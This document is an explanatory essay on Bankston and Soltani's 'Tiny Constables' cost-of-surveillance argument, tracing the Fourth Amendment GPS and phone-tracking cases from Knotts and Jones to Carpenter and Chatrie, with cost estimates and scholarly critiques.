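# Bankston and Soltani's "Tiny Constables": the falling cost of surveillance, from GPS tracking to AI

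## How expense protected privacy, and the case that made it a legal question

Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani's *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014) is a short essay in the Yale Law Journal Online about what happens to privacy when following people becomes cheap. Following a suspect around the clock for a month used to take a team of agents, several cars and perhaps a helicopter. Police could afford that only in unusually important cases, so the expense protected most people from being followed, without any need for a law. A GPS tracker removes most of that expense, and Bankston and Soltani argue that courts should replace the lost practical limit with a legal one.

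When the essay appeared, Bankston was policy director of the Open Technology Institute at the New America Foundation, a think tank, and Soltani was an independent researcher and consultant on consumer privacy and security. The idea began as a talk Soltani gave at a 2012 conference on security and human behaviour. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, a blog post about the essay, Soltani also mentions a congressional hearing at which Representative Gowdy asked Catherine Crump, a civil-liberties lawyer, how GPS tracking differs from following someone on the street. The question is fair because an officer tailing a car can collect the same facts as a device fixed underneath it, and for nearly thirty years the Supreme Court's leading decision on tracking had treated the two alike on public roads.

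### What counts as a search

The legal argument depends on what counts as a "search" under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". To get a warrant, a judge's order authorising a search, officers must show probable cause and describe what they intend to search or seize. Police usually need a warrant to use a technique that counts as a search. If a technique is not a search, the amendment doesn't limit it, and police may use it on anyone without evidence or a judge's approval.

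For a long time, courts looked to property to decide whether surveillance was a search. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court found no search where agents had tapped telephone wires from the street, because nobody had entered the defendants' houses or offices. *Katz v. United States* (1967) ended that approach. Agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth, and the Court found a violation although the device never penetrated the wall. It made no difference that passers-by could see Katz in the booth because, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* recounts, he could justifiably keep out "the uninvited ear", though not "the intruding eye". Later courts took their test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion, under which a search occurs when the government violates an expectation of privacy that a person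 actually holds and that society recognises as reasonable.

In the 1970s the Court narrowed this protection with the third-party doctrine. Under this doctrine, a person generally loses Fourth Amendment protection for information given to someone else, such as the records a bank keeps (*United States v. Miller*, 1976) or the numbers a caller dials through the telephone company (*Smith v. Maryland*, 1979). Police need a warrant to listen to a call, but the amendment does not apply when they record which number the caller dialled. The law professor Orin Kerr uses this contrast, among others, to show how arbitrary the rules can look (*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, 2011). The doctrine could also remove protection from location data, because a mobile phone company knows roughly where each of its customers is.

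### The beeper cases

The Court first dealt with electronic tracking in the 1980s, when police used beepers, radio transmitters that gave off a periodic signal. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers had a beeper placed in a container of chloroform that a suspect was buying, then followed the container by car to a cabin. The beeper did not transmit its location, so someone had to stay close enough to pick up the signal. The officers lost the signal during the drive and found it again about an hour later only with the help of a receiver in a helicopter.

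The Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows everyone where the car is going, and a police car following at a distance could have seen the same things. Knotts objected that such a rule would permit round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. The Court replied that if "dragnet type law enforcement practices" ever came about, there would be "time enough then" to consider whether different principles applied. It also declined to equate police efficiency with unconstitutionality, a phrase that Bankston and Soltani expected critics to use against them.

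A year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Court held that agents had conducted a search by monitoring a beeper after its container entered a private home, because an officer who secretly went inside to look for the container would have needed a warrant. Kerr reads the two decisions together as leaving police with the powers they had before beepers existed, when they could watch the street but not the inside of a house. Kerr concedes that the practical result is odd, since officers must switch the beeper off when the container goes indoors.

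In both cases, officers still had to follow the beeper by car, so each investigation took people and hours. GPS devices record or transmit a position by themselves, which removed the need to follow, and lower courts disagreed about whether the beeper rule still applied. Judge Richard Posner held in 2007 that it covered a GPS device on a single suspect's car, but he left open whether mass use might be different. In 2010 Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, held that a month of GPS tracking of one car was already the kind of dragnet that *Knotts* had declined to rule on. The government appealed Ginsburg's ruling.

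### *United States v. Jones*

A joint task force of the FBI and the Washington police suspected Antoine Jones, who ran a nightclub in the city, of drug trafficking. In 2005 the government obtained a warrant to put a GPS device on a Jeep registered to Jones's wife. The warrant required agents to install the device within ten days and inside the District of Columbia. They installed it on the eleventh day, in a car park in Maryland. The government conceded that it had not complied with the warrant but argued that it had never needed one.

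For 28 days the device fixed the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet and sent more than 2,000 pages of data to a government computer. The trial judge excluded the data from the garage next to Jones's home but admitted the rest, citing *Knotts*. The data connected Jones to a house that held $850,000 in cash and 97 kilograms of cocaine. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison. The appeals court reversed the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that reversal in *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that there had been a search, but they disagreed about what made it one.

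Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five, based the decision on the fact that officers had attached the device to the car. "The Government physically occupied private property for the purpose of obtaining information," Scalia wrote, and a car is one of the "effects" that the amendment names. In the majority's view, *Katz* had added a privacy test to the old property rule without replacing it, so the Court did not need to decide what privacy Jones could expect on public roads. It left open whether the same tracking would be unconstitutional if officers never touched the car, though it observed that, under existing cases, they could have watched Jones for four weeks with a large team and several vehicles. The Court also did not decide whether a search of this kind always requires a warrant, because the government had not argued in the lower courts that the search was reasonable without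 one.

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan, agreed with the result but rejected the majority's reasoning. He wrote that attaching a small, light object to the underside of a car was trivial and that the important thing was the long-term tracking. The majority's rule, he argued, would protect nobody if the government persuaded manufacturers to build a GPS tracker into every car.

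The paper's title comes from this disagreement between Alito and Scalia. Both sides accepted that the Court must preserve the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in 1791. Alito thought it almost impossible to find anything like GPS tracking in that period, and asked whether anyone could imagine a constable hiding in a coach to monitor its owner's movements. Scalia answered in a footnote that such a constable would be trespassing, and that anything the constable learned would be the product of an unlawful search. Alito replied in another footnote that this would have required "either a gigantic coach, a very tiny constable, or both", as well as a constable of incredible fortitude and patience. Bankston and Soltani went on to develop the argument behind the joke, which is that no rule against month-long tracking existed in 1791 because no one could have done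 it.

Alito made the same point later in the opinion, writing that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Tracking a car constantly for four weeks would have taken many agents and vehicles, and only an investigation of unusual importance could have justified the expense. Even with a beeper, the job would have been exceptionally demanding. People could therefore reasonably expect that police would not, and in most cases "simply could not", record every movement of a car for so long. Alito accepted short-term tracking on public streets, but not four weeks of tracking in investigations of most offences.

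Alito limited his conclusion to "most offences". He left room for a different answer where the crime was extraordinary, because police might have mounted a long operation in such a case even with the old methods. This is consistent with the rest of the reasoning, since expense never protected a suspect whom police thought worth the money, but it makes the rule hard to apply. Scalia objected that no precedent made the existence of a search depend on the crime under investigation, and that Alito had not explained why four weeks was "surely" too long. He asked how the rule would treat two days spent tracking a suspected seller of stolen electronics, or six months spent tracking a suspected terrorist. Alito replied that officers in doubt can always seek a warrant, and that legislatures may be better placed than courts to draw detailed lines. He also admitted that the *Katz* test is partly circular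 and that technology can change the expectations it measures, because people who dislike being tracked may come to accept it as inevitable.

Justice Sotomayor supplied the fifth vote for Scalia's majority but wrote separately, agreeing with Alito that long-term GPS tracking violates expectations of privacy in most investigations. Five justices therefore shared that view, although the decision did not rest on it. Sotomayor thought even short-term tracking deserved scrutiny, because a record of someone's trips can reveal their religion, politics, illnesses and sexual life. She added that because GPS tracking is cheap and secret, it escapes two ordinary checks on police abuse, "limited police resources and community hostility". She also suggested that the Court might have to reconsider the third-party doctrine, since people now hand over a great deal of information just by using a phone or shopping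 online. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the Court later took up location records held by companies.

### Surden, Kerr and Ohm

Bankston and Soltani wonder, half seriously, whether Alito had read the legal scholar Harry Surden, who gave a general account of practical protections five years before *Jones*. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) begins by observing that law, prices and social norms all restrain people, and so do physical and technical obstacles, which Surden calls structural constraints. Some of these are deliberate, like a fence. Others, which Surden calls latent, are unplanned by-products of the state of technology.

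Paper court records are Surden's example of a latent constraint. Anyone could read them, and they often contained social security numbers and financial details. But a reader had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and search through perhaps thousands of pages, so hardly anyone looked for a stranger's details. That protection disappeared once courts put searchable documents on public websites, even though no legislature had repealed a law.

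Surden describes the lost protection as a right, borrowing a definition from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. You have a legal right in this sense when other people have a duty not to do something to you. If difficulty stops them as reliably as a law would, you have a structural privacy right, which works like a legal one. While it lasts, it can be stronger than a legal right, because an obstacle prevents the act, while a law only threatens punishment afterwards. But a new technology can suddenly remove the obstacle. Surden calls this a rights-shift and compares it to the repeal of a privacy law, except that nobody decided to make the change. The absence of a law is therefore poor evidence that society chose to leave something unprotected, since legislators may never have had a reason to think about it.

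Kerr's theory of equilibrium-adjustment is narrower and concerns how judges respond to changes in the contest between police and suspects. Courts tighten Fourth Amendment rules when a new tool makes evidence much easier for the government to obtain, and loosen them when a new tool helps criminals, to restore the earlier balance of power. As a baseline, Kerr imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither side has any tools. Kerr argues that cars receive weak protection because they let smugglers move contraband quickly and out of sight, and courts compensated by allowing searches without a warrant. Kerr presents the theory as both a description and a defence of what courts have done.

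Surden and Kerr would sometimes give different advice. Surden asks policymakers to consider whether a lost protection is worth replacing. He points out that obstacles often block harmless conduct too, so a new law might reasonably protect less than the old difficulty did. In Kerr's account, judges try to restore the earlier level of police power. He also warns them against acting too soon, because a rule made before a technology stabilizes is likely to be wrong.

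A court that wants to restore a balance has to know how far it has shifted, and Kerr's theory provides no way to measure that. His *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012), a reply to a critic, cites all three opinions in *Jones* as examples of the theory. If Scalia's rule and Alito's both count as adjustments, a court cannot use the theory to choose between them.

Paul Ohm, another law professor, accepted Kerr's account in a 2012 article, *The Fourth Amendment in a World Without Privacy*, but asked for what it lacked, objective measures of "how much the playing field has tilted". Police who used a new technology would have to give the court statistics on its effect on criminal investigations. Ohm suggested that solving a crime should take as long on average today as it did in the past, but admitted this was unorthodox and left the choice of the best statistic to later debate and litigation.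 Bankston and Soltani adopted Ohm's demand for numbers but chose to compare the financial cost of obtaining the same information with and without the new technique. That cost is easier to work out than the average time to solve a crime, and it is specific to the technique before the court.

Alito's opinion in *Jones* also lacked this figure. He had reasoned from the difference between costly and cheap surveillance without pricing either, and had declined to say how large the difference must be before the law should respond. The scholar Stephen Henderson called the result "an empirical opinion without any empirics". By the time "Tiny Constables" appeared, interpreting the separate opinions in *Jones* had become what Bankston and Soltani call a cottage industry; at a 2012 conference, more than a dozen scholars entered a contest to extract a usable rule from them. Bankston and Soltani set out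 to provide the prices and use them to determine how large a difference should matter legally.

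## What tracking cost, and the tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani estimated the cost of ten ways to track a suspect's movements. They modelled each on the *Jones* investigation, with federal agents trying to follow one vehicle continuously and secretly through a city and its suburbs. Police often combine methods, but the essay prices each one separately to make them easier to compare.

The estimates cover only marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more investigation. They include wages, fuel and service fees, but not the purchase price of a car or tracking device, because an agency spreads that over years and many cases. Bankston and Soltani also count only the cost of obtaining the locations, and leave out the time someone later spends reading them.

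Most of the figures depend on how much an agent's time costs. The average base salary for FBI agents below management grades was $65,552, which Bankston and Soltani raise by about 20 per cent to adjust for location. Agents also get 25 per cent extra because they must average 50 hours a week, and benefits add roughly another third. The total is $130,962 a year for 2,600 hours, or about $50 an hour.

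One agent on foot therefore costs $50 an hour, but a suspect can easily spot or lose a single follower. Surveillance teams instead use a "box", in which agents position themselves around the target so that one can follow whichever way the target goes. Bankston and Soltani assume a team of five, a number that a former FBI agent confirmed to them. For a box of five cars, they put one agent in each and add $5 an hour per car for running costs, assuming the suspect drives for a quarter of the day. The total is $275 an hour, of which $250 is wages. Five agents may be too few, since FBI director Robert Mueller told a congressional panel that a physical surveillance team took "six, eight, 12 persons", as Yost reported in *FBI chief describes GPS problem from court ruling* (2012).

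With a beeper, one car can replace five, because the signal shows the direction of a target two to four miles away. Two agents and a car cost $105 an hour, and fitting and removing the beeper adds $200 in wages. A Stingray, which locates nearby phones by imitating a mobile phone mast, also needs two agents in a car but no installation.

A GPS device costs the same $200 in labour to fit and remove, plus a subscription of about $40 a month, and nobody has to follow the car. In 2012, 83 per cent of the police agencies in a survey of more than seventy used GPS to track suspects. Phone companies charge to locate a customer's phone. In 2009 Sprint charged $30 a month, AT&T $100 to start and $25 a day, and T-Mobile $100 a day.

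Over 28 days, the length of the tracking in *Jones*, Bankston and Soltani arrive at these costs:

| Method | What the money pays for | 28 days | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert car pursuit | Five agents in five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| Beeper | Two agents in one car, plus installation | $70,760 | $105 |
| Stingray | Two agents in one car | $70,560 | $105 |
| GPS device | Installation and a month's service | $240 | $0.36 |
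| Phone carrier | Company fees | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

The cost of tracking falls sharply only when agents no longer have to be on duty while the suspect moves. A beeper still requires two of the five agents, while GPS requires none once the device is in place.

Published figures differ on how much cheaper GPS is than pursuit. The table gives a ratio of 770, while the essay's text gives "nearly 775". Soltani's blog post describes GPS as only 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow someone. That is about right for a single day of tracking, when the whole installation cost is spread over 24 hours and GPS costs $10 an hour.

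### The rule

Soltani told Forbes that a drop in cost this large makes the methods "different not just in quantity but in kind", as quoted in Digital Trends' *Cell phone tracking costs as little as $0.04 an hour*. The tenfold rule is meant to define how large the drop must be. Under the rule, a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if tracking with it costs a tenth or less of what the same tracking would cost without it. In Surden's terms, a rights-shift has then occurred, and police would usually need a warrant.

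The rule gives the results Bankston and Soltani want in the Supreme Court's tracking cases. Covert pursuit by car costs about 2.6 times as much as a beeper over 28 days, so using a beeper on public roads is not a search, as the Court held in *Knotts*. A beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as GPS, so month-long GPS tracking is a search, as five justices thought in *Jones*. Tracking through a phone company is also a search under the rule, because a beeper costs nearly sixty times as much as the three carriers' average of about $1.80 an hour over 28 days.

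This agreement is weaker evidence for the rule than it may appear, because Bankston and Soltani derived the rule from the same cases. They concede that the tenfold threshold is "somewhat arbitrary" but defend it as a benchmark that courts can easily apply. The exact number hardly matters for month-long tracking, where the two ratios are 2.6 and 295, so a threshold of five or a hundred would separate beepers from GPS just as well.

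The rule does avoid one weakness in Alito's reasoning. Alito relied on what society expects the police to do, but Kerr objected that very few people know how common secret surveillance is, so their guesses are a poor basis for law. The rule relies instead on costs such as salaries and service fees, which a court can look up.

Mass tracking, which the Court left as an open question in *Knotts*, would always be a search under the rule. When a system follows many people at once, the cost of tracking each additional person approaches zero, so pursuit will always cost more than ten times as much. Judge Posner had thought it too early to dismiss mass tracking as merely "an efficient alternative to hiring another 10 million police officers". Bankston and Soltani reply that the Fourth Amendment should apply precisely because it is such an alternative. Several justices had raised the same worry when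 the Court heard *Jones*. Chief Justice Roberts asked the government's lawyer whether it would be a search if agents put GPS devices on "all of our cars" and monitored the justices for a month.

By its own figures, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use at the time of the decision. At five agents per target, it would have needed 15,000 agents to follow 3,000 people without them, and in May 2013 it had 13,785. It would have been 1,215 short even if every agent had dropped all other work and stayed on duty around the clock, which Bankston and Soltani note is humanly impossible. If agents worked the 50-hour week that the two use to calculate wages, keeping five on duty for all 168 hours of a week would take about 17 people, so the entire bureau could have followed roughly 820 suspects.

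News reports from 2012 differ on what happened to those devices. The FBI's general counsel, Andrew Weissmann, said that the ruling had prompted the bureau to turn off nearly 3,000 of them, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court Ruling Prompts FBI to Turn Off 3,000 Tracking Devices* (2012). But NPR's *FBI Still Struggling With Supreme Court's GPS Ruling* (2012) reports that government lawyers had spent the preceding weeks getting warrants, and that agents were left with 250 devices they could not turn back on. NPR's figure suggests that the FBI could get warrants in most of the other cases. Where it suspected someone but lacked probable cause, it replaced the trackers with teams of six or eight agents, so surveillance became expensive again for the people against whom the government had the least evidence.

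### One day of GPS tracking

Alito accepted short-term tracking without saying where it ends, and NPR took the opinion to mean that two days would probably be fine. The tenfold rule is stricter. Bankston and Soltani do not work out the point at which GPS tracking becomes a search, but it follows from their prices. For T hours, a beeper costs $200 + $105T, while GPS costs a flat $240. GPS is therefore ten times cheaper once the beeper would have cost $2,400:

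200 + 105T = 2,400, so T is about 21 hours.

A full day of GPS tracking is a search by this calculation, and an afternoon of it is not.

The answer also depends on which older method a court uses for comparison. Five-car pursuit costs $275 an hour and reaches $2,400 after about 9 hours. A single agent on foot costs $50 an hour and reaches that total after 48 hours. Bankston and Soltani choose the beeper because it was the previous generation of technology, but a defence lawyer would have good reason to argue for comparison with five-car pursuit, and a prosecutor could answer that the police would really have sent one officer.

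The tenfold rule gives odder results for phone tracking. Bankston and Soltani write that phone tracking requires Fourth Amendment protection "for any length of surveillance", although the shortest period they price is a day. One hour with a beeper costs $305. Sprint's fee is $30, less than a tenth of that, but AT&T's charge for the first day is $125. An hour of tracking would therefore be a search on Sprint's network but not on AT&T's. The companies set these fees, though federal law limits them to reasonable costs, so a price change could change what the Constitution protects.

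A court could avoid such results by applying the rule to a technique in general, regardless of how long a particular investigation lasts, and much of the essay reads as if Bankston and Soltani intend this. Officers would then know in advance whether they needed a warrant, which they can't if the answer depends on how long the tracking turns out to last. But every use of GPS would become a search, even for ten minutes, which would eliminate Alito's distinction between short and long tracking. The court would also need a standard period for comparing costs, and the essay does not propose one.

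### What the prices leave out

Leaving out equipment makes devices look cheaper than they are, which makes it easier for them to meet the tenfold rule. But the law professor Matthew Tokson (2020), in *The Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy*, considers marginal cost the practical measure, because each investigation's share of fixed costs is usually small and hard to work out. He must be right about a month of tracking, since equipment would have to add more than $6,800 to each GPS investigation before a beeper stopped being ten times as expensive. For a single day of tracking, an extra $32 would be enough.

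The cost of reading the data has a similar effect. If an agent had spent a 50-hour week on the data in *Jones*, GPS tracking would have cost $2,500 more, but the total would still have been less than a twenty-fifth of the cost of using a beeper. For one day of tracking, one hour of an agent's time reviewing the results is enough to take GPS outside the tenfold rule. The conclusion five justices shared about four weeks of tracking therefore holds under almost any correction to the prices, but the stricter conclusion about one day does not. Recorded conversations take far longer to review than lists of locations, and the cost of reviewing them is central to security technologist Bruce Schneier's argument about AI.

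A larger surveillance team would make little difference to the result for beepers under the tenfold rule. Pursuit would have to cost more than $1,050 an hour before a beeper was ten times cheaper. That would take about twenty agents in ten cars, while Mueller's highest figure was twelve people.

The Stingray is the hardest case for the estimates. Bankston and Soltani conclude that it is not cheap enough to trigger the rule because it needs two agents in a car. Including the price of the device would strengthen that conclusion. But they price it as a way of following one person, when a Stingray can also collect the locations of other phones nearby. If it picked up four phones in a crowd, the cost would be about $26 per phone per hour, less than a tenth of the cost of following each owner with five cars.

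Tokson distinguishes the total cost of surveillance from its unit cost, the cost of each piece of information, and is particularly concerned about methods that police can easily extend to large groups. By unit cost, a Stingray looks much more like mass tracking than like a beeper. Bankston and Soltani's own argument about mass tracking supports the same comparison, but they do not apply it to the Stingray. They say only that agents who use a Stingray to locate someone inside a private space may still be conducting a search, as agents in *Karo* were when they monitored a beeper inside a house.

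### A series of smaller falls

A rule based on sudden drops in cost can miss a gradual one. Suppose one invention cuts the cost of following someone from $275 an hour to $55, a second cuts it to $11, and a third to about $2. Each is a fivefold fall, so a court that compared each technique only with the one before it would never find a search, even though tracking had become 125 times cheaper overall.

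The law review article *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law as a whole has this fault. Lawmakers react to "chops", technologies that suddenly make surveillance much easier and pose an obvious risk of harm. They ignore "nicks", such as cameras in doorbells and glasses, which tend to reduce the cost of surveillance less and seem tolerable one at a time. People get used to each nick, and because legal protection depends on what privacy they reasonably expect, it shrinks. Spencer (2002) had similarly argued that a test based on expectations cannot account for the cumulative effect of successive encroachments, because people who have adjusted to one no longer feel that privacy was ever possible there.

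Measuring cost avoids part of this problem. Even if people get used to being tracked, the price of five agents and five cars stays on record, and a court can still compare a new technique with it. The protection is lost only if the court keeps replacing the old price with a newer, lower one.

In a footnote, Bankston and Soltani follow Kerr in writing that a court should take its baseline from the time before the relevant technological change, which for GPS means the time of beepers. They place GPS and phone tracking in the same generation, so it does not matter that phone tracking isn't ten times cheaper than GPS. A court could likewise treat three fivefold falls as one generation and compare the final cost with the original $275. But the footnote gives no test for when one generation ends and another begins, and a run of small improvements may have no obvious dividing point.

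Precedent adds to the difficulty, because a technique can become much cheaper after a court has approved it. In *Smith v. Maryland*, where the Court found no search, the police had collected only a few days of one man's dialled numbers. The government could later collect such numbers in vast quantities at little cost, and work out from them whom people know and even their sexual preferences. Tokson points out that the 1979 ruling still controls. Tokson would let lawyers cite a large change in cost as a reason to distinguish or overturn an old decision, but expects that courts would still adjust too little out of respect for precedent.

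Bankston and Soltani propose cost as one factor among others to supplement the reasonable-expectation test, and the tenfold rule as only one way of using it. They invite better estimates and expect much litigation over what to count. They hope a defence lawyer will at least try a cost-based argument to have GPS or phone data excluded from a trial, and ideally win. They cover only location tracking and leave drones, communications surveillance and data mining to later work.

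## Whether falling cost should decide what counts as a search

The argument for tying the Fourth Amendment to cost does not depend on the number ten. It has four steps:

1. Expense used to limit how many people the police could follow, and for how long.
2. This limit protected a degree of privacy worth keeping.
3. Technology has removed the limit.
4. Courts should put a legal limit in its place.

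Hardly anyone disputes that following a person for a month was once very expensive and is now cheap. People disagree about whether the limit that high cost once placed on surveillance deserved protection, and whether judges should be the ones to replace it.

### Whether the old privacy was worth keeping

Nobody decided how much it should cost to follow a car, and practical obstacles like this sometimes protect people who deserve no protection. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), which Tokson quotes, the Supreme Court gave the example of a burglar in a summer cabin out of season. The burglar may have every reason to expect that nobody will notice, but the law does not recognise that expectation as legitimate. If a cheap camera made the burglar easier to catch, no one would ask the courts to make it as hard as before. Bankston and Soltani therefore need a reason to value the privacy that expense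 protected, beyond the fact that people once had it.

In reply to critics, Bankston and Soltani quote the Court's aim of preserving the degree of privacy people had against the government in 1791. That aim fits poorly with their method, because they compare GPS with beepers and explicitly decline to go back to costs at the founding. Their rule would preserve roughly the privacy Americans had in the early 1980s, a period that has no special status in the Constitution.

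Tokson offers a better reason, which is that police with limited money tend to choose the most promising investigations, so they mostly use expensive methods on people they have some cause to suspect. Heavy spending is also more likely to be noticed by someone who answers to voters, and cheap surveillance escapes both checks. Tokson cites evidence from low-cost video monitoring in England, where many of the offences cameras picked up were minor, such as loitering or underage smoking. In a substantial share of the interventions, homeless people or groups of teenagers were removed from commercial areas although nobody had committed a crime. That evidence concerns cameras, not location tracking, but it suggests that when watching costs little, the authorities watch people for reasons that would never have justified paying a team of agents.

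Cheap surveillance also helps solve and prevent crimes, and a rule that made it as difficult as before would give up some of that benefit. Lehman, who defends ubiquitous cameras as a way to suppress crime, suggests that they would eventually reduce the number of people entering the criminal justice system. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, replied by imagining such a camera watching Lehman's own house. It would deter or record burglars, but its operators could also log his deliveries, note when he walked the dog and see when his children left for school. The example shows that preventing crime can't be the only consideration. But it is persuasive largely because the camera watches a home, where the law already protects people most, and a camera at a road junction would record far less about him.

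The robbery behind the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows the benefit. In May 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Officers had witnesses and camera footage, but more than three weeks later they still had no suspect. They then obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over location data for phones near the building around the time of the robbery. The data eventually led them to three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

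But the officers in that case had a warrant. Counting a technique as a search does not forbid it, so this objection matters only for crimes that police could solve with cheap tracking but don't have enough evidence beforehand to persuade a judge. Geofence warrants may involve many such crimes, because police use them when they have no suspect, and it isn't obvious what would give them probable cause to look at each phone in the area. The Court sent that question back to the court of appeals.

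### Efficiency and power

In *Knotts*, the Court refused to treat a police technique as unconstitutional just because it makes police work more efficient. Bankston and Soltani agree on that point. They call improvements in efficiency desirable and object only to "radical increases in police power due to rapid technological change" that arrive without new legal limits.

This reply requires a way to distinguish power from efficiency, and price alone does not provide one. Shining a torch into a dark car costs an officer almost nothing, but the Court has held that it is not a search. Tokson lists other cheap techniques that the Court has allowed, including sniffs by police dogs. The Court has also found searches where the work was slow and costly, as when officials travelled to search an office or arson investigators went through a fire-damaged home.

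Month-long GPS tracking differs from the torch in that it reveals a great deal about a person and police can easily extend it to many people. In their final paragraph, Bankston and Soltani call for Fourth Amendment protection when "highly revealing surveillance" costs pennies a day. Their tenfold rule doesn't require the surveillance to be highly revealing. Adding that condition would exclude the torch, but judges would then have to decide what counts as highly revealing, and the rule would lose some of the objectivity that Bankston and Soltani claim for it.

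Justice Gorsuch raised a version of the same problem in *Chatrie*. He asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should count as a search when an officer could tail the same man for just as long without conducting one. Both methods may reveal the same facts about him. On the cost argument, the difference is that the officer can follow only one person, while police with access to phone records can track anyone. The man would therefore be protected largely because of what the technique would allow police to do to everyone else.

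Kerr's complaint about the separate opinions in *Jones* was more practical. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), he wrote that nobody had coherently explained how to apply their logic to other techniques. The mosaic theory is the idea that observations which are not searches on their own can amount to one when police combine them. The tenfold rule partly answers Kerr, because it gives a result for any technique whose cost a court can compare with that of an older one. But some new techniques have no older equivalent. Tokson points out that the heat pattern of a house, which police can now read with a thermal imager, may once have been hard to obtain at any price. If the earlier cost was effectively infinite, the rule makes collecting any new kind of information a search, however trivial the information is.

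### Legislatures, budgets and companies

A critic can agree that falling costs have removed a valuable protection and still want legislatures, rather than judges, to replace it. Justice Alito suggested in *Jones* that legislatures may be better at drawing detailed lines, and he made the point again in his dissent in *Chatrie*. He argued that even after *Katz* the Court had left legislatures primarily responsible for regulating new investigative methods, and had hesitated to add constitutional rules where legislatures had made reasonable ones. One of his examples is a DNA collection scheme that the Court upheld partly because a state statute controlled how officials could use the records.

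Legislatures can set retention periods and penalties, which a court deciding one defendant's case cannot. But if a technique is not a search, police may use it on anyone until a legislature acts, and Surden noted that legislators may have had no reason to write a rule while the surveillance was still difficult. Surden addressed his proposal to policymakers in general, so the case for replacing a lost protection doesn't depend on judges being the ones to replace it.

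*Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes limiting how many searches and seizures police may carry out over a given period. A budget would imitate the old constraint of expense more closely than a warrant requirement does, because expense forced police to choose among investigations, whereas a judge considering a warrant asks only whether that one is justified. A warrant requirement doesn't cap the total number of searches, and the geofence warrants Google received rose from 982 in 2018 to more than 11,000 in 2020.

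A budget for searches would require a way to count them, which is hard to choose when police search large databases. The warrant in *Chatrie* first produced data on 19 phone users, so police might count it as one search or as 19. The limit itself could easily be as arbitrary as the tenfold cost threshold in "Tiny Constables." A budget would also still require a definition of a search, because police could use any technique outside that definition as often as they liked.

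Google restored the barrier for its own records. In July 2025 it began storing Location History, the data that police had used to find Chatrie, on users' devices instead of its servers. Google told the Court that it could therefore no longer respond to geofence warrants for that data. In Surden's terms, this is a new structural constraint, and it may protect people more reliably than a warrant requirement. But Google could reverse the change without approval from a court or legislature.

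### *Carpenter* and the lower courts

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court explicitly considered cost in its reasoning. Police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack shops had ordered phone companies, without a warrant, to hand over cell-site records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter. These records show which phone mast a handset connected to and when. They located Carpenter an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, and that police generally need a warrant for them.

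The majority repeated Alito's observation from *Jones* that long surveillance had once been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". It described phone tracking as "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient compared to traditional investigative tools". The tenfold rule gives the same result, because on Bankston and Soltani's figures a week of phone tracking cost at most $700, while a week with a beeper cost $17,840, more than 25 times as much.

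Those figures are for following someone from now on, but the police in *Carpenter* wanted to know where a suspect had already been, which no number of agents could learn by starting to follow him. Before phone companies kept location records, police who had not watched someone at the time had to rely on whatever witnesses and documents they could find. The Court treated this new ability to look back as a separate reason for protection, along with how much the records reveal and how hard they are to avoid creating. Cost was therefore only one of several considerations, and the Court did not rank them.

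Tokson's 2020 article, which examines 50 rulings in 41 Supreme Court cases, is the most systematic attempt to work out how much cost matters. Tokson concludes that three principles guide the justices' intuitions: how intimate the place or information is, how much information the government seeks, and how much the surveillance costs. He expresses their relationship as a formula, in which a search occurs when

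xI + yA − zC > T.

Here I is intimacy, A is amount, C is cost, and x, y and z are the weights judges give them. T is the level at which the threat to privacy becomes unacceptable. Cost has a minus sign because expensive surveillance is less likely to be a search. Tokson does not think anyone can put precise numbers into the formula, so he also gives a rule of thumb that the Court usually finds a search only when at least two of the three principles favour that finding. Where two conflict and the third is neutral, intimacy counts most, then cost.

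Tokson reports that this fits the vast majority of the cases. However, he derived the three principles from the same decisions they are meant to explain, and most of those opinions mention only one principle or none. He calls cost probably the least recognised of the three. His article is therefore stronger evidence that the decisions are consistent with a concern about cost than that courts reached them because of that concern.

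His later study, *The Aftermath of Carpenter*, examined what judges discussed in all 857 federal and state judgments that applied *Carpenter* between June 2018 and March 2021. Tokson (2021) summarises the results in *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts*. Of these judgments, 217 gave a definite answer on whether a search had occurred, and 129 of those discussed at least one factor from *Carpenter*. Judges mentioned the amount of data in 116 decisions, its revealing nature in 93, and whether a person had disclosed it automatically or by choice in 61. They discussed cost "only occasionally", but it generally influenced the result when they did.

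*The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States* (Tokson 2022) describes a test emerging from these decisions that consists of the three common factors and leaves out cost. Tokson regrets this and recommends that more courts consider cost, because judges could use the general cost of a technique to address large-scale surveillance without a complicated analysis. But the study also found that the number of people a technique affects had virtually no influence on results, and several courts expressly rejected it as a factor. The cost argument relies heavily on concern about how many people are affected, so lower courts may be resisting that concern as well as the cost calculations.

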